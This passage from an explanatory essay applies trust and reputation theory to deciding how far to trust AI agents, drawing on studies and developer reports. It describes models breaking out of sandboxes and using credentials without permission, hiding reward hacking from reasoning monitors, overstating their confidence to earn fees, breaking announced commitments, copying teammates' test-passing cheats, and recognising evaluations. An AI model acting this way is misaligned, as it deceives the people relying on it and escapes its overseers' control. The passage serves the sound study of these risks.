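When one copy of a model fails, every customer learns something about their own copy. In the Bayesian example, q drops from 0.95 to 0.73 for all of them, and they stop trusting the model at the same time. Unlike the lenders Bhaskar and Thomas study, they have good reason to do so even when the failure harmed someone else. The developer could lose them all, so the incentive results apply to the developer even if the prospect of losing customers doesn't affect the model's behavior.

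The shared record can also be very large. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. An earlier search of 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents, and the company came across a fourth only later, while collecting material for METR. The larger search found nothing else as serious. No employer has a comparable record of an employee's conduct, but the usefulness of such a large record depends on the quality of the search.

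Copies are comparable only if they work under similar conditions. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but Fable has stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards. A clean record for Fable is evidence about the model and its safeguards together, so it is weaker evidence about Mythos.

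### New versions and retraining

In the earlier example of a replaced agent, the principal gave even odds that the old type had survived. When one AI model replaces another, usually only some traits survive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that in long conversations the model did better than its predecessor on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. A principal should therefore decide separately for each trait how much of the old record to carry over.

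Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in newer ones.

Retraining departs further from the theory because a developer can change what the agent is like, whereas a lender can only give a borrower reasons to repay. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, made a similar change to a small open model, Qwen 2.5-7B, without retraining it. They measured how the model's internal activity differed between altruistic and selfish answers, then added that difference back in while the model played a game. With $100 to divide between itself and another player, the model gave away $15 on average without the intervention and up to $55 with it, even though the payoffs were the same and nobody had threatened it.

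Sun and Zhang also tried to make the model more forgiving. An AI judge rated its answers as more forgiving, but its choices became less forgiving in games where the other player had already betrayed it. It wrote about rebuilding confidence and favoured sending small amounts, around $30 out of $100. A principal should therefore judge a retrained model by its actions.

Retraining can also teach a model to hide a fault. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites work by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor could detect cheating by reading a model's reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, heavily trained agents kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their reasoning. After a developer has trained a model against a particular check, the principal needs a different check.

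If retraining has removed the fault, refusing the new version has no effect on the system, and a myopic principal would trust it immediately. The refusal still matters to the developer, who decides how much to spend on retraining.

### An agent that earns a fee when trusted

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, study an agent that has a reason to overstate its chances of success. A user can do a task herself, which takes effort e and always succeeds, or pay the agent a smaller fee c to try. Success is worth r to her. She is myopic, so she delegates when

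chance of success > 1 − (e − c)/r.

If success is worth 10 to her, the effort of doing the task herself is a loss of 5, and the fee is 2, then she gains 3 by delegating when the task succeeds and loses 7 when it fails, compared with doing it herself. The ordinary trust threshold, with her own work as the alternative, is therefore 0.7.

The agent knows whether each task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. It might succeed on, say, 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. An honest agent reports what it knows, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most in fees, which it collects even if it fails. More capable agents find more tasks easy. The user is unsure how capable the agent is and whether it is honest, and she sees how a task turns out only if she delegates it.

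Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is never an equilibrium in their two-round game. If the user believed every report, she would blame bad luck whenever an agent reported high confidence and then failed. A strategic agent with a hard task could then claim high confidence, collect the fee and keep its reputation even if it failed. Because a strategic agent would do this, the user would be wrong to believe every report.

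In the last round, strategic agents report high confidence on every task. With these numbers, the user should delegate on a high report only if high reports include at least two easy tasks for every bluff. If half of all tasks are easy, she should delegate only if she is at least 50% sure that the agent is honest. If 80% are easy, she should delegate even to an agent that always bluffs.

In the first round, an agent whose reputation would survive a failure bluffs on every hard task, however much it values later work. If one failure would end the user's trust, bluffing earns the agent a fee but carries a 70% chance of losing its future fees. It still bluffs every time unless those future fees are worth more than about 1.4 times today's fee. Above that threshold, it bluffs less often but doesn't stop, because if it never bluffed, the user would excuse failures and the agent would have a reason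 to bluff again. Making the agent even more patient doesn't reduce its bluffing further, but in equilibrium the user forgives failures more often.

An agent can also have reason to understate its confidence, since a task it doesn't get can't damage its record. But it will report low confidence on an easy task only if the user thinks honest agents are a minority and therefore trusts low reports at least as much as high ones.

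Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's place and gave it its true chance of success. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and on 98% of the easy ones. Where the theory predicts that an agent should always bluff, the model bluffed 72% of the time. It put the chance that the user would act on a high report at about 68%, when she was certain to do so. Given its own estimates, it almost always chose the report that would earn it more.

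The researchers also gave the model real mathematics questions and let it estimate its own chances of answering correctly. When they asked outside the game, its average confidence was about 10 points higher than its accuracy. The game widened that gap to 19 points. It also reduced the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers from 0.285 to 0.139, which made the model's reports much less useful for deciding which answers to trust.

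A user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could gain by delegating to an honest agent. If she knew exactly how the agent bluffs, she could recover about 20 of those 68 percentage points. No user could recover the other 48, because the agent gives high reports on most hard tasks as well as nearly all easy ones, and no way of interpreting the reports can reliably separate the two. If every agent is strategic, a trusting user does worse than she would with no agent unless at least 64% of agents are of the abler type.

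The model's instructions created the incentive, so the 56% does not measure how often commercial agents exaggerate. But it does mean that the incentive results can apply to a system with no money or career of its own. A user could rely on the agent's results on similar tasks instead of its stated confidence. She could also ask for the estimate in a separate conversation, where no work depends on the answer.

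### Announcements that nobody enforces

In the Confidence Game, the agent can lose later fees. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what language models do when there is no penalty for breaking their word but other players can remember it. Five agents played ten rounds of a game. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do and then chose its action. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and gave each of the others a trust score from 1 to 5. The study used six games and three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick.

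How often a model broke its announcements depended heavily on the game. In groups made up of a single model, GPT-5.2 broke them 15% of the time in one game and 97% in another. The rates ranged from 0% to 62% for Claude and from 10% to 99% for Llama. Claude's 0% rate came from a game in which the reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so an agent that promises effort and withholds it lowers its own reward too. A good record in that game would be poor evidence of how an agent would behave in a task where cheating benefits it.

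In the games with the most broken announcements, the private plan had already described the deviation in over 90% of cases. In a game where one player must volunteer to take a loss for the group, however, GPT-5.2 planned only 4.5% of its deviations in advance.

An AI agent that breaks its word sometimes helps the others instead of betraying them. In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally, so each does better by ordering the expensive meal, but all do better if everyone orders the cheap one. Llama agents broke their word 98% of the time, saying they would order the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one, and each earned 2.99 per round. GPT-5.2 agents broke their word almost as often, but they all ordered the expensive meal and each earned 2.00.

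An agent can also keep its word and still behave badly. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played this game together, both first announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were truthfully announcing the expensive meal. Their trust scores rose from about 1.3 to 4, while their earnings stayed at 2.00. A principal that estimates q from kept promises needs to check what the agent promised.

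Repeated play sometimes led to more honesty even without any penalty. In all-Claude groups, broken announcements in the Diner's Dilemma fell from 100% in the first round to 6% in the second, then settled between 12% and 28%. But GPT-5.2's broken announcements in the volunteering game rose from 10% to more than a third.

The agent that believed the others' announcements earned the least. Four Claude agents announced that they would order the cheap meal, and a single Llama agent in their group ordered it, but the Claude agents then ordered the expensive one. Llama earned 0.02 per round while the Claude agents earned 2.62. It kept taking the announcements at face value, and the gap lasted all ten rounds. Llama earned slightly less when it announced last, after hearing everyone else.

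Every agent was instructed to maximise its own outcome, but agents in many real deployments would not be. Shi and colleagues also warn that the private plans, as text the models produced, may not reflect what drove their choices.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

In 17 experiments, Vaid studied about 20,000 agents that had explicit instructions not to cheat. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. An agent could honestly submit correct code and fail the test, stop and report the problem, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

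Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Others worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' submissions, including whether an automatic check had accepted each one. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. One sentence in the instructions could also lead agents to cheat without seeing others do it. When told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 44% of single agents cheated, compared with 6% of agents not told this.

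Catching a cheat discouraged copying much less than deterrence theory would suggest. Vaid had an AI reviewer read the code and approve or reject it. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. In another experiment, a note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the teammate had been penalised cut copying only from 96% to 68%.

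One explanation is that the agents learned how to cheat from the record. Every honest solution they saw had failed the test, and the cheat was working code that passed. A public record of misconduct can therefore do harm if the agents it is meant to deter can read it. The detailed incident register suggested earlier would need to be kept out of the files that AI systems use in their work.

A warning worked better if it came early, before the system had accepted a cheat. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% still copied one that the system had accepted. Switching to a fresh copy also helped. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a new copy took over with only the first agent's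 notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. A principal can erase an AI system's memory of a colleague's unpunished cheating, which is impossible with a human contractor.

Cheating also spread in networks of 256 agents where nothing was labelled as accepted. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

These results make it risky to estimate q for a team from tests of single agents. If each of 16 agents independently has a 7% chance of cheating in the first round, there is a 69% chance that at least one will. If the automatic check accepts that cheat, most of the team may cheat too.

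Most of the experiments used a single model, and all of them used programming problems with a faulty test. Other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found that an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. These two results came from different tasks as well as different versions, so a customer should be wary of assuming that either will hold for the next Claude model.

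### Reading a developer's test results

In a cybersecurity test, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 35%.

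Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used files or credentials from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and its successor, Mythos 5.2, in 3.1% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

To turn these rates into q, a principal has to consider how often a job would present a similar temptation. The table assumes that the model behaves in real work as it did in the test, and that each temptation is independent of the others.

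| Temptations per job | q for Mythos 5 | q for Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 7 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| 20 | Below 0.01 | 0.53 |

The old model falls below the running example's threshold of 0.8 with a single temptation, while the new one still meets it with up to seven. Removing stray passwords from the agent's workspace can therefore raise q as much as using a better model would.

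The assumption that models behave the same way in tests and in real work is doubtful. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in AISI's alignment tests. A model can consider that possibility without believing it, and a model that suspects a test may behave no differently. But suppose the same 96% applied to Anthropic's sandbox test. If suspicion made no difference, the rate of misconduct in real use would be the 3.1% found in the test. If suspicion prevented all misconduct, every instance would have come from the other 4% of scenarios, and the rate without suspicion would be about 78%.

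The upper figure is extreme, but the test alone can't rule it out. Evidence from ordinary use can help. For Mythos 5.1, the version in between, Anthropic reported that fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions involved misbehaviour, and that it was aimed at finishing the user's task, not at any goal of the model's own. That rate covers all kinds of work, most of which probably gave the model little incentive to misbehave, and includes only what the monitoring caught.

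Suspicion can also do harm, because a model that mistakes real use for a test may be less careful about the consequences. In the four incidents Anthropic's search found, the test instructions wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access.

A developer's overall risk rating cannot replace this calculation, because a model can be very unlikely to cause a catastrophe and still be too likely to misuse a customer's password. Anthropic, for example, rates the risk of catastrophic misalignment in Mythos 5.2 as low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees, though he calls such assessments "a function of vibes".

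### Which permissions to grant the new version

Suppose a company used Mythos 5 as a coding agent until the model used a password without permission. The company now has to decide what to let Mythos 5.2 do. It expects one such temptation per job and considers two explanations for Mythos 5.2's better test results. Either the model has improved and will misbehave 3.1% of the time, or it has only become better at recognising tests and will misbehave 39% of the time, like its predecessor. If the company thinks the two explanations are equally likely, q is 0.79.

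The gains and losses below are invented, in the units of the running example.

| Permission | Gain if it behaves | Loss if it doesn't | Average payoff, q = 0.61 | Average payoff, q = 0.79 | Average payoff, q = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest changes only | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Edit a separate test copy | 0.7 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Edit the live system, with backups out of its reach | 1 | 4 | −0.95 | −0.05 | 0.85 |
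| Edit the live system with administrator passwords | 1.2 | 40 | −14.87 | −7.47 | −0.08 |

The company should let the new version edit the test copy. If the company were sure nothing had changed, it should accept only suggestions. If it took the test result at face value, it should allow access to the live system. Administrator passwords aren't worth granting in any of these cases. They add only 0.2 to the gain, so the misconduct rate would have to be below about 0.55% to justify them.

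Live access needs a q of about 0.91, not 0.8, because the test copy is a worthwhile alternative. That requires the company to be at least 83% sure that the improvement is real.

The company can get there by watching the model work on the test copy. Each time the model faces a real temptation and behaves, the odds that it has improved rise by a factor of about 1.6. After four of these occasions, the probability that it has improved is 86% and q is 0.92, so the company can grant live access. A single act of misconduct at the start would divide the odds by about 13 and lower q to 0.64, so the company should go back to accepting only suggestions.

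Because copies share a type, those four occasions could come from other customers with similar work, perhaps within a day. They count only if someone would have noticed misconduct and the model had no reason to think it was in a test. They count for much less if the model might be waiting to misbehave until it has live access, as in a treacherous turn, so the company should give it access to one small part of the live system at a time.

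AISI had to make a similar decision after its own incident and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing resumed about two months later. By then AISI had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designed its tests. These changes limit what a misbehaving model can do, so they were worth making whether or not the next model was more trustworthy.
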